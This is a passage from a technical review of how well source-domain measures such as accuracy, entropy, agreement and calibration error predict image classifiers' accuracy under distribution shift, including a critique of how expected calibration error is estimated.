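In the table, source entropy with source error scores 0.705, slightly below 0.712, although according to the paper's text every measure improves the ranking when each group has its own coefficients. The reason given is that the regression could always give a useless measure a weight of zero. But the regression minimises squared error on 70 per cent of the data, which need not improve the ranking of the rest. Source entropy probably added a little noise.

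### Entropy on unlabelled target images

Target entropy did better than source error on average, but the lead comes from a single dataset:

| Dataset | Target entropy | Source error |
|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST | 0.853 | 0.744 |
| VLCS | 0.557 | 0.625 |
| PACS | 0.662 | 0.732 |

Weighting the datasets by their number of networks gives 0.731 for target entropy and 0.711 for source error. These are very close to the published averages, so RotatedMNIST seems to have half the weight in them. With equal weights the order reverses, with 0.691 for target entropy and 0.700 for source error. On the two datasets of natural images and drawings, source error was the better predictor, even though target entropy uses unlabelled images from the target domain.

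Vedantam and colleagues offer an explanation for the strong result on RotatedMNIST. Suppose networks are trained on digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees, and the possible targets are 0 and 15 degrees. The networks do better at 15 degrees, which is closer to the training angles. Entropy reflects this difference because the networks are more confident at 15 degrees than at 0, whereas source error is the same for both targets.

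This shows what unlabelled target images add, but it concerns the difficulty of a *target*, and someone choosing a network for one target needs an order of *networks*. The explanation can account for the higher correlation only if the groups mixed results from several targets. If they did, target entropy could score well without ranking the networks correctly on any one target. Four invented results show how:

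| Network | Target | Target error | Target entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 degrees | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 15 degrees | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| A | 0 degrees | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 0 degrees | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Over all four rows, the rank correlation between entropy and error is 0.6. But within each target, network B has the lower error and the higher entropy, so choosing the network with lower entropy would pick the wrong one both times.

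The gain from combining target entropy with source error also depends on labels that a practitioner would not have, because the regression weights were fitted to the target errors of networks tested on the same domains. The figure of 0.812 requires a separate set of weights for every group, whereas 0.777 requires only one set, though nobody has shown that this set would carry over to a new dataset. Vedantam and colleagues hoped the measures would point towards better theory and did not propose them as selection tools.

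Vedantam and colleagues also used only two architectures, a small convolutional network for the digits and a 50-layer residual network, pre-trained on ImageNet, for the other datasets. They considered architecture secondary and focused on hyperparameters. Two of the datasets, PACS and VLCS, have only about 10,000 images each. To check whether their results depended on the training method, they trained another 3,000 networks on VLCS with CORAL, an algorithm that aligns the statistics of a network's features across the source domains. Most measures, including entropy, behaved much as they had with ERM.

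### Ranking many architectures on one target

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared networks on one unlabelled target set at a time, which avoids mixing easy and hard targets. Its pools were also more varied, with 65 networks of different architectures on CIFAR-10 and a mix of ordinary classifiers and models that match images to text on ImageNet. Target entropy had an average rank correlation of 0.580 with accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.847 on camera-trap photographs to 0.023 on CIFAR-10 images with heavy added noise, and was 0.400 on ImageNet-V2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. The drop from 0.734 to 0.580 could come from the single targets or from the mixture of architectures, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate these causes.

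Part of the problem is that a network can be confident because it has collapsed onto a few classes. If it predicts "dog" with near-certainty for every image in a balanced ten-class set, its entropy is close to zero and its accuracy is 10 per cent. Deng and colleagues therefore favour measures that also increase when predictions are spread over the classes. The best was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of output probabilities for all images. It averaged 0.883 and scored 0.939 on the noisy CIFAR-10 images.

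Another signal in the comparison, average thresholded confidence, uses source labels to correct each network's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions above it equals source accuracy, then reports the share of target predictions above the same threshold. It averaged 0.760 and scored 0.994 on ImageNet-V2, compared with 0.400 for entropy. Raw confidence is hard to compare between architectures, and even a single correction per network can help a great deal. The correction fails when the shift changes how confidence relates to accuracy, as on the noisy CIFAR-10 images, where thresholded confidence scored only 0.220.

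### Agreement without calibration

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such signals, all of which use unlabelled target inputs, on 1,444 networks and 29 shifted datasets. Agreement, which predicts accuracy from how often networks give the same answers, had the highest correlation on both PACS (0.909) and VLCS (0.777). Thresholded confidence scored 0.708 on PACS and 0.472 on VLCS.

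In the theory behind agreement, if the networks from one training procedure are collectively calibrated for every class, the rate at which two of them disagree equals their expected error rate. Yu and colleagues tested whether agreement needs this calibration to be a useful signal. They measured calibration error on ImageNet and on two shifted sets, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells from different experimental batches). Calibration error was far higher on both shifted sets than on ImageNet, and much higher on RxRx1 than on ImageNet-R. Agreement nevertheless ranked the networks better on RxRx1 (0.979) than on ImageNet-R (0.926).

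Ranking networks requires less than the theory provides. If disagreement were half the error rate for every network, it would badly underestimate error but still rank the networks correctly. The comparison uses two shifted sets and concerns calibration on the target, so it does not settle whether *source* calibration helps. It does show that a signal can work well where its networks' probabilities are unreliable.

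Other signals were less robust to this. On RxRx1, the change in average confidence between source and target had a rank correlation of −0.738 with accuracy, while thresholded confidence, which is computed from the same output probabilities, had a correlation of 0.983.

Agreement also failed on some targets, with a rank correlation of −0.637 on Camelyon17, the tissue-slide task, and −0.530 on a set of chest X-rays from ill women. All ten signals did worst on targets made up of a subgroup for which a shortcut fails. In the CelebA photographs, for example, most people with blond hair are women, and the target consists of blond men. Yu and colleagues suggest that networks confidently classify these men as not blond. The spurious network in the earlier two-feature example had the same defect. When Yu and colleagues split PACS by class, which creates subgroups without a shortcut, agreement's correlation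 was at least 0.677 in every class.

The benchmark does not list source accuracy among its ten signals, so it compares ways of using target images but does not show how much they improve on using none.

### Comparing circuits across source domains

A more recent method again uses only source data. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues score a network by how similarly it processes a class in different source domains. They add small trainable layers to a frozen pre-trained network and switch off individual units to see which ones affect the network's score for each class. These units and their influence on one another form a graph, called a circuit. For every pair of source domains, the circuit alignment score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.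 A network with a high score uses similar circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and in cartoons, and different circuits to recognise horses.

They tested 48 networks on PACS, from four architectures, four training objectives and three regularization settings. The score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with target accuracy, compared with 0.73 for source accuracy, 0.66 for target entropy, 0.63 for the change in confidence from source to target, 0.61 for source entropy and 0.58 for thresholded confidence. They did not include ECE or NLL in the comparison. Source entropy was again a weaker predictor than source accuracy, as it was on their other two benchmarks, Office-Home (0.56 against 0.68) and DomainNet (0.49 against 0.62).

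However, these baselines may come from an earlier study. On PACS, source accuracy scores 0.73, target entropy scores 0.66, and a measure that compares the most sensitive parameter directions on source and target images scores 0.21. Vedantam and colleagues reported 0.732, 0.662 and 0.212 for the same measures on PACS. Different sets of networks would be unlikely to produce such close matches, and Banerjee and colleagues do not describe how they computed these baselines. If they took the values from the earlier study, then 0.88 and 0.73 come from different networks, and the advantage over source accuracy is unproven.

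Among their networks, those trained with ERM cluster at the low end of target accuracy and those trained with invariant risk minimization at the high end, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in DomainBed that ERM did as well as the specialised algorithms. Such large differences between training objectives make a pool easier to rank than one containing only the 100 hyperparameter settings of a single algorithm. The score also depends on having several source domains to compare. Banerjee and colleagues found that its rank correlation with target accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52 when there was only one.

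## Calibration and log-likelihood in 31,000 fine-tuned networks

Vedantam and colleagues did not measure calibration error, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well it ranks networks. Wenzel and colleagues computed ECE and NLL on held-out source images for over 31,000 fine-tuned networks and compared both with the networks' error on other datasets. Averaged over all tasks, source ECE did not predict target error, though on individual tasks the relation could be strong in either direction. Source NLL predicted target error better than ECE but worse than source accuracy, and using it alongside accuracy barely improved the prediction.

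### Nine architectures and ten tasks

The study follows the usual practice of fine-tuning networks that someone else pre-trained on ImageNet. It fine-tunes each one on a single source dataset, whereas DomainBed trains each network on several domains at once.

The pre-trained weights came from a public library and covered three convolutional networks (ResNet-50d, DenseNet-169 and EfficientNetV2), three transformers (ViT-B, DeiT and Swin) and three networks that mix information across the image with fully connected layers (gMLP, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP). The 36 source datasets fall into ten tasks, and datasets in the same task share their classes but differ in how the images look. In most tasks, each dataset is used once as the source, with all the others as targets. Four tasks come from the WILDS benchmark, which fixes one source set and one target set for each.

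| Task | Images | Source datasets | Source-target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVIRO | simulated interiors of ten car models | 10 | 90 |
| DomainNet | photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art and others | 6 | 30 |
| PACS | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 4 | 12 |
| VLCS | photographs from four collections | 4 | 12 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product pictures, everyday photographs | 4 | 12 |
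| Terra Incognita | camera-trap photographs from four locations | 4 | 12 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides | 1 | 1 |
| FMoW | satellite images | 1 | 1 |
| iWildCam | camera-trap photographs | 1 | 1 |
| RxRx1 | microscope images of cells | 1 | 1 |

Wenzel's team tried 24 settings for every architecture and source dataset, combining two learning rates, 10 or 100 passes through the data, fine-tuning of the whole network or only a new output layer, and three augmentation policies, including no augmentation. They ran all 24 on the full training set and again in two few-shot settings, with 100 and 10 images per class. They had picked this small grid from a wider sweep of four learning rates and four training lengths on three datasets, and it included the best combination for each architecture.

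The final grid accounts for 9 × 36 × 24 × 3 = 23,328 of the roughly 31,000 networks. The rest probably come from the preliminary sweep. If that sweep used the same augmentations, fine-tuning modes and training-set sizes, it had 7,776 runs, which brings the total to 31,104.

The sweep removed many settings that work badly, which may have lowered the correlations, because networks that fail outright are the easiest to rank. Vedantam and colleagues studied a wider range of settings, which may partly explain why source and target error had a correlation of 0.712 in their study and only 0.49 here.

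For each network, the team recorded classification error, NLL and ECE, along with two measures from other branches of robustness research. Adversarial error is the error on images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network. Demographic disparity here reflects how differently the network treats two groups of images (not people) chosen by an algorithm. The team took all these measurements on held-out source images and on the targets, and all but adversarial error on copies of the source images with 17 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths.

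### One correlation for each pair

Each score in the study is an average of Spearman's coefficients, one for each of the 172 pairs, with equal weight for each task. With the full training set, a coefficient covers 216 networks. In a slightly rearranged notation, the score of a measure $A$ as a predictor of a measure $B$ is

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\;\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i \in T_t}\rho_i(A,B),$$

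where $T_t$ is the set of pairs in task $t$ and $\rho_i$ is the rank correlation on pair $i$.

Pooling the pairs would be very misleading. DeiT's average source and target errors were 1.4 and 21.9 per cent on the car interiors, and 92.5 and 93.9 per cent on the cell images. Plotting just these two tasks together would produce a steep trend.

SVIRO supplies 90 of the 172 pairs, so a plain average over pairs would mostly reflect results on car interiors. Weighting each task equally avoids this, but the single FMoW pair then counts as much as all 90 SVIRO pairs together, and the four WILDS pairs make up 40 per cent of every score. The pairs are also not fully independent, because some share networks. The networks fine-tuned on PACS sketches, for example, appear in three pairs, one for each of the other PACS domains.

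### Error, log-likelihood and calibration error

Among the source measures, source error was the best predictor of target error, both on average and on every task. Its average rank correlation with target error was 0.49, which is moderate. If the scores followed a two-dimensional normal distribution, the network with the lower source error would also have the lower target error in about 67 per cent of random pairings, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

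Source NLL was a weaker predictor than source error and added little or no information after adjustment for it. This may be because NLL includes a calibration term. If that term has no stable relation to target error, it only adds noise to the accuracy signal. For example, if NLL had a rank correlation of 0.8 with source error and were related to target error only through it, its score would be roughly 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.39, where 0.49 is source error's score, and its adjusted score would be zero.

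Source ECE predicted neither target error nor target NLL, even though it was associated with classification error on the source domain. Wenzel and colleagues attribute this to source ECE being a poor predictor of target ECE, so any link between calibration and accuracy on one domain does not carry over to the other. They compared how well each measure on the source domain predicted the same measure on the target. Adversarial error transferred best and ECE worst.

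A weak correlation between ECE and error on the source could produce the same result without any special problem in transfer. If source ECE had a rank correlation of 0.3 with source error and no other connection to the target, its expected score would be about 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.15. An effect that small is hard to detect across ten tasks with conflicting results. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that someone choosing a network should use the source labels to compute accuracy.

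ECE on the artificially corrupted source images predicted target ECE considerably better than ECE on the clean ones did. ECE was the only measure for which corruption helped in this way. Corrupted images may therefore be useful to practitioners who need trustworthy probabilities on new data, but this result does not help them find the most accurate network.

### Sixteen measures and four factors

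The team also looked at all the measures together with a factor analysis, a standard method for finding a few hidden variables that explain most of the variation in a table. Each row was one network fine-tuned on a full training set, up to 7,776 of them. Each of the 16 columns was a measure on the source images, on the corrupted images or averaged over the targets. The method approximates every standardized column $c_i$ as a weighted sum of the factors,

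$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \dots + \lambda_{ik} f_k,$$

and the weights $\lambda$, called loadings, show which measures move together. Wenzel and colleagues kept four factors because only four eigenvalues reached the usual cut-off of 1, the variance of a single standardized column. A few NLL values were as large as 10 billion, which must come from networks with absurdly large raw scores. To stop these networks from dominating the analysis, the team compressed NLL with the function $10(1 - e^{-x/10})$. It turns 0.5 into 0.49 and 5 into 3.9, and it never exceeds 10.

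Classification error, NLL and adversarial error shared one factor, on both the source images and the corrupted ones. Another factor appeared in almost every target measure but in no source measure, so part of what happens under shift does not show up in any source measure in the table. ECE and demographic disparity each had a factor mostly to themselves. The team concluded that calibration is largely independent of classification error, while NLL is closely related to it.

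This analysis has a weakness that the pairwise correlations avoid. The rows mix networks from all 36 source datasets, and the description mentions no standardization within datasets. Some of the variation shared by source error and target error may therefore come from differences in dataset difficulty, as in the example of the car interiors and the cell images. The separate factor for ECE shows that calibration does not simply follow dataset difficulty, but it can't show how ECE ranks the networks fine-tuned on any one dataset.

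### Opposite signs on different tasks

The average score for ECE hides large differences between tasks. Better source calibration was strongly associated with higher target accuracy on Terra Incognita but strongly associated with lower accuracy on FMoW. Wenzel and colleagues found the same reversal for demographic disparity.

If a measure's rank correlation with target accuracy is 0.6 on five tasks and −0.6 on the other five, the average is zero, the same as for a measure unrelated to target accuracy. Using an unrelated measure amounts to choosing a network at random, but using this one reliably leads to one of the worse networks on five of the tasks. Anyone who knew the sign of the correlation for each task in advance could use the measure, but finding the sign takes target labels, which would make the measure unnecessary.

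The team checked whether task difficulty explains such differences. They defined difficulty as the drop in accuracy from source to target, as a share of source accuracy, and plotted the correlations against it. The plots were noisy and showed no clear pattern for ECE, NLL or any other measure they plotted. Even if a pattern had emerged, difficulty defined this way can't be calculated without labelled target data.

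The reason for the reversal is unclear. One possibility is that fine-tuning a whole network makes it more accurate but also more overconfident than training only a new output layer. Augmentation might have a similar effect, since in one version of the paper it raised accuracy and worsened calibration. On FMoW, where source accuracy carries over well to the target, the more accurate networks would then be worse calibrated, and the sign for ECE would be negative. If so, adjusting for source accuracy would remove most of the negative relation. The per-task correlations are unadjusted, so they can't test this explanation.

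The evidence from FMoW is also weaker, because its figure comes from one pair, while the Terra Incognita figure averages over 12. Random error in a correlation over 216 independent networks would be only about 0.07, but these 216 networks stem from just nine sets of pre-trained weights. A few architectures that happened to be both accurate and badly calibrated on the satellite images could by themselves produce a strong negative correlation.

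### Where a second signal could help

How much a second signal could add to source accuracy depends on which of four shapes the plot of target accuracy against source accuracy takes. In Wenzel and colleagues' example of a rising line, the shift from DomainNet's clip art to its sketches, a second signal could only correct small deviations from the line. It could add the most in their example of a vertical line, the shift from PACS sketches to photographs, where networks with similar source accuracy differ in target accuracy.

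From DomainNet's infographics to its quick drawings, target accuracy stays nearly flat as source accuracy rises, so even a perfect ranking of the networks would gain little. Between two camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita, target accuracy does vary among networks, but a signal such as calibration can explain the differences only if they reflect stable properties of the networks rather than chance.

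The team seems to have sorted the plots by eye, and the boundaries between the shapes are not sharp. They write in their appendix that all DomainNet pairs show a clear functional relationship, although one of those pairs is their example of the flat line.

They also published the average source and target error of each architecture on each task, with hyperparameters chosen on source validation data. These averages allow a rough check of how well source error orders the nine architectures:

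| Task | Shape of most plots | Source error | Target error | Rank correlation across nine architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | rising | 47–56% | 54–62% | 0.98 |
| Office-Home | rising | 13–22% | 34–50% | 0.97 |
| SVIRO | vertical | 1–5% | 22–27% | 0.85 |
| Terra Incognita | flat or cloud | 13–19% | 64–74% | 0.75 |
| PACS | rising or vertical | 3–9% | 33–52% | 0.33 |

Source error orders the architectures fairly well even on SVIRO, where almost all the plots are vertical. The team remarked that in the vertical cases the order of the networks looked largely random from pair to pair, but the averages over 90 pairs may still favour the same few architectures. Someone with only one target would see the noisier order from a single pair.

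A better signal would help most on PACS, where DenseNet and ViT-B have nearly the same source error (6.1 and 6.3 per cent) but target errors of 52.3 and 41.5 per cent. Choosing ViT-B over DenseNet would lower target error by almost 11 points, but nothing in the study suggests that source ECE can be used to tell them apart.

Averaged over all tasks, the source and target errors of the nine architectures have a rank correlation of 0.99 in the published version of the paper. The same calculation gives 0.69 in another version, which reports higher errors for every architecture. Both figures are well above 0.49 because average error over many datasets is easier to predict than the error of an individual network on an individual target.

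### Do more accurate networks ever do worse?

Wenzel's team saw no falling trend and therefore advised maximizing source accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) dispute both the observation and the advice in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They argue that falling trends do occur and that earlier studies missed them because of the networks they chose to compare.

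Their main example is Camelyon17. They took ten DenseNets that differed only in their pre-training seed, froze each one and retrained its last layer with ten further seeds for 1 to 10 epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the same frozen network, those trained longer tended to have slightly higher source accuracy and lower accuracy on the unseen hospital. In some plots, this pattern is visible only on close inspection.

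To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues trained further sets of 24 classifiers in parallel with an added penalty for relying on the same features. The penalty sums the products of the classifiers' gradients, so it is large when they respond to the same changes in the input. In these larger sets, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell. They also reproduced the vertical line from the larger study with their own data by keeping only the classifiers trained for 10 epochs and plotting all the pre-training seeds together. Differences between the frozen networks then hid the falling trend within each network.

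They also trained standard architectures with common methods on five further datasets and found falling trends, of varying strength, on four. Two of these were a Wild-Time dataset of research papers and Waterbirds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird. The Waterbirds result is hardly surprising, because the dataset was built with a misleading shortcut. But it answers one objection to the Camelyon17 experiment, because it does not depend on a special penalty.

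*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy on a version of FMoW with added label noise. The usual positive correlation returned when the labels were clean, or when early stopping kept the networks from fitting the noisy labels.

This dispute weakens the general advice more than it does the finding about calibration. If target accuracy often falls as source accuracy rises, source accuracy is an unreliable guide on some targets, and the average of 0.49 may partly reflect which networks and epochs the researchers sampled. ECE could in principle help in these cases, because a network that has memorized noisy labels should be confident and often wrong on held-out source images, which would raise its ECE. But Teney and colleagues compared only accuracies, so this is a conjecture.

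Teney and colleagues concede that the frequency of falling trends is difficult to estimate. Wenzel and colleagues allow that such trade-offs may exist but expect them to be rare on test sets not designed to be adversarial. Someone with only source data can't find out whether the trend is falling in their case.

### Accuracy on further domains and on ImageNet

When a task has several target datasets, the strongest predictor in the study is a network's average accuracy on all of them except the target of interest. This requires more labelled data. For a network fine-tuned on PACS sketches and meant for photographs, it is the average accuracy on art paintings and cartoons. Wenzel and colleagues found that this held-out accuracy predicted target accuracy better than source accuracy did. It also retained significant information after adjustment, while the other source measures mostly did not.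 They call it the most reliable selection procedure they considered.

The idea resembles leave-one-domain-out validation in DomainBed, but no network has to be retrained because the extra domains are used only for testing. It does require labeled examples of the same classes from at least one domain other than the source.

The advantage would probably be smaller with unrelated datasets, because the extra datasets come from the same collection as the target. In SVIRO, they are interiors of other cars made with the same simulation. The four WILDS tasks have no further domains, so the held-out score is available only for the other six tasks, and the comparison with source accuracy is fair only on those six. Calibration on the held-out domains was a less reliable guide than accuracy on them, and the sign of the relationship again depended on the task.

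The pre-trained network's ImageNet accuracy before fine-tuning is an easier signal to obtain. It was linked to target error, and after adjustment for source error it was among the strongest predictors. Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches or a re-collected test set, added little predictive information.

Anyone can look up a public model's ImageNet accuracy, but all fine-tuned versions of an architecture share the same one, so it takes only nine values in this study. It can help in choosing a pre-trained model to start from, but not in choosing a learning rate or augmentation. The nine models also differ in their pre-training. ViT-B, for instance, was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset, yet it had higher source and target errors than DeiT and Swin. Wenzel and colleagues warn that differences in pre-training, including optimizers, schedules and augmentations,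 probably confound comparisons between architectures.

### Limits and later studies

The team ran each configuration once and reports that repeating runs with other random seeds would have added to the roughly 17 GPU-years of computation already used. This matters little for an average over 172 pairs, because chance differences between runs tend to cancel. It matters more for the single-pair tasks and the vertical plots, where differences in target accuracy could come from the configuration or the seed. In Teney and colleagues' experiment on Camelyon17, ten pre-training seeds produced similar source accuracy but different target accuracies. In a grid with one set of weights per architecture, such differences would look like properties of the architecture.

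Wenzel and colleagues estimated ECE only with ten bins, and both the number of bins and the choice of estimator can change how networks rank by ECE. Others can repeat the test with different settings using their released code, *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Inspector*, a library that fine-tunes networks and measures accuracy, calibration error, NLL and other metrics on more than 40 datasets.

In the more recent *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), the researchers trained several architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10 until training accuracy exceeded 99 per cent, with test accuracy between 88 and 95 per cent. They then froze the features and measured how well a new linear classifier could use them to sort a different dataset with different classes. Conventional measures taken on CIFAR-10 only weakly predicted this accuracy, while some measures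 of the geometry of the features could identify networks that would do badly. This agrees with the larger study but is a weak replication, because the original probabilities no longer apply to the new classes and the task becomes reusing features.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports one clear case in which choosing by source ECE would have rejected the best network under shift. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was worse calibrated on source data than the older Vision Transformer, but on corrupted images it had higher accuracy and lower ECE than every other architecture tested. Temperature scaling largely removed ConvNeXt's source miscalibration, which fits the earlier argument that raw ECE partly reflects the scale of a network's scores. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) presents a method for training accurate and calibrated networks. Their performance under shift varied with the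 dataset and the type of shift, and the paper treats robustness to shift as distinct from source calibration.

All of these networks, like the 31,000, classify images. A benchmark on molecules suggests that source scores predict target scores less dependably in other domains. In *BOOM* (2025), models predict chemical properties of molecules unlike those in their training data. Across all the properties, source and target scores had a moderate distance correlation of 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also captures nonlinear relations. Models with low source scores also had low target scores, but high source scores did not guarantee high target scores. For the dipole moment and the gap between two electron energy levels, the correlation was not significant.

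## How far the result depends on the way calibration is measured

Wenzel and colleagues estimated ECE in only one way, with ten bins on held-out source images. If that estimate is poor, source calibration could rank networks better than their average suggests. Random error in the estimate would hide a real relation, and systematic error could create or reverse one.

### Bins and small samples

ECE compares averages within each bin, so errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example in which a two-class network makes 450 predictions at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at confidence 0.58, all right. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins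 and ECE rises to 0.465.

Using many bins causes the opposite problem. ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated network has confidence near $p$ everywhere and its $n$ predictions fall evenly into $M$ bins, the expected ECE is roughly

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{n}}$$

instead of zero. For 1,000 predictions at 0.8, this is about 0.03 with 10 bins and 0.06 with 40.

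Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to measure the bias of expected calibration error (ECE). They generated outputs from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. With 200 examples and 15 bins, ECE was systematically well above zero. For miscalibrated models, too few bins can also make ECE too low, and the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* derives upper bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimises it. In another simulation, Roelofs's team needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a miscalibration of 2 per cent. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10 per cent.

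The small-sample bias in ECE varies between networks, so it can change their ranking. It is larger for better-calibrated networks, which makes the best-calibrated ones harder to tell apart. It also depends on confidence. With 1,000 predictions in 10 bins, a perfectly calibrated network's expected ECE falls to about 0.007 when its confidence is 0.99 instead of 0.8. In small samples, ECE is therefore lower for more confident networks even when all of them are perfectly calibrated. If the confident networks are also the accurate ones, source ECE partly reflects source accuracy, which the adjusted score is designed to discount.

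### Crowded bins and networks near chance

Networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions land in the top bin. Nixon's team notes that one or two bins typically determine most of ECE. If all predictions fall into one bin, ECE is the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy. This also holds with more bins if the network is overconfident in each, because the gaps then have the same sign and add up to the overall difference.

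An overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, since confidence can't exceed 1. On SVIRO, where source errors averaged 5 per cent or less, overconfident networks can therefore differ in ECE by only a few hundredths. Sampling error in a small test set can be nearly as large as those differences.

When accuracy is very low, ECE can favour the worse network. On the cell images of RxRx1, the architectures had source errors of 88 to 98 per cent. Suppose one network is right 2 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 3 per cent, and another is right 12 per cent of the time with an average confidence of 30 per cent. If both are overconfident at every level, their ECEs are 0.01 and 0.18. Choosing by ECE would pick the first network, which has learned almost nothing. Better binning or a more precise estimate would not help, because that network really is the better calibrated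 of the two.

### Equal-count and class-wise versions

Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass or adaptive bins, each hold the same number of predictions, which spreads the crowded top of the range over more bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins consistently had less bias than equal-width bins. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibrated versions of one network, using calibration measures with between 10 and 50 bins. The rankings from different bin counts had an average rank correlation of 0.59 when the bins were equal-count and 0.37 when they were equal-width.

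Roelofs and colleagues also proposed using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. For each of ten networks, they used their measure, standard ECE and a reference estimate of the true error to choose among three recalibration methods. Their measure led to the same choice as the reference for seven networks, and standard ECE did so for three.

Class-wise versions address a different fault. ECE covers only the predicted class and pools all classes, so overconfidence on cats can cancel underconfidence on dogs. The static calibration error (SCE) of Nixon and colleagues treats each class separately. For class $k$, it bins all inputs by the probability that the network gives to $k$. It then takes the average absolute gap $g_k$ between that probability and how often $k$ is the true class, with each bin weighted by its share of the inputs. For $K$ classes, the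 result is the plain average of these gaps:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K}{K}.$$

A simpler variant uses only the highest probability but computes the error separately for each class. For one network on ImageNet, this variant gave 0.224, while ECE gave 0.067. Small samples probably explain part of the difference, because ImageNet has only about 50 validation images for each of its 1,000 classes.

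Nixon and colleagues also ranked ten networks of one architecture by each of 32 versions of calibration error. Depending on the type of measure, the average rank correlation between versions was 0.43 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.11 to 0.35 on the much easier MNIST digits. The choice of measure seems to matter most when the networks are nearly perfect.

### What noise does to a correlation

Random error in a measure pulls its correlation with anything else towards zero, an effect called attenuation. For linear correlations and errors unrelated to the true values or to each other,

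$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_x R_y},$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the *reliabilities* of the two measures. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured values that comes from real differences between networks. Rank correlations shrink in a similar way.

Suppose the networks are about 90 per cent accurate and overconfident at every confidence level, and that their true ECEs have a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose also that true ECE has a correlation of −0.5 with target accuracy, and that target accuracy is measured without error.

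| Source test images | Sampling error of ECE | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Even with 200 images, the correlation would be clearly positive. For a correlation of 0.5 to shrink to 0.05, 99 per cent of the variation in ECE would have to be noise (a reliability of 0.01). The table also somewhat overstates the effect of noise, because the networks share the same test images. Unusually hard images raise the ECE of every network, so they change the ranking less than independent errors would.

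The spread of 0.02 is an assumption, and reliability would be lower where the networks are more alike. One could measure reliability directly by splitting the source images in half, computing every network's ECE on each half and correlating the two sets of values.

### A hundred measures on the NATS-Bench networks

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, compared measures of calibration on a much larger pool of networks. They evaluated 117,702 of the about 117,900 trained image classifiers in NATS-Bench, a public collection that systematically varies network architecture. The paper calls these unique networks, but the total counts each of 39,234 architectures three times, once per dataset. Of these architectures, 6,466 differ in how their layers connect and 32,768 in the width of their layers. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet with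 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels.

Each network has 102 scores. Ninety come from five binned measures, each computed with nine bin counts from 5 to 500, before and after temperature scaling. Tao and colleagues compared how the scores rank the networks using Kendall's coefficient, the share of network pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It also runs from −1 to 1.

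Despite its faults, ECE ordered the networks much as most other measures did, including the equal-count version, two measures without bins, NLL and the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities). Class-wise measures agreed less well, and the class-wise error with equal-count bins correlated negatively with the others on the small ImageNet. Tao and colleagues suspect that some of its bins cover too wide a range of probabilities. The size of the test set supports this. With 3,000 images, each class has about 25, but each of 15 equal-count bins has 200 predictions, so even the top bin for a class consists mostly of images of other classes.

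Because these measures agree, a different formula would probably not have reversed the result for ECE. Sampling error could still have affected all of them, since they use the same test images.

The number of bins had little effect on ECE until the networks were temperature-scaled. After scaling, ECE doubled with 100 bins and quintupled with 500, and the ranking of networks with 500 bins barely correlated with the ranking with 100. This would be expected if most of the unscaled networks were overconfident at every confidence level, since ECE is then the same for any number of bins. Scaling removes the shared overconfidence and leaves small gaps between confidence and accuracy in both directions, mixed with noise. Wenzel and colleagues don't mention recalibrating their networks, so their choice of ten bins probably had little effect on the ranking.

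The rankings of the networks by ECE before and after scaling were almost uncorrelated. A study of raw ECE therefore can't show whether the miscalibration left after scaling predicts target accuracy. Testing that would be harder, because the differences in ECE that remain after scaling are small and depend heavily on the bins.

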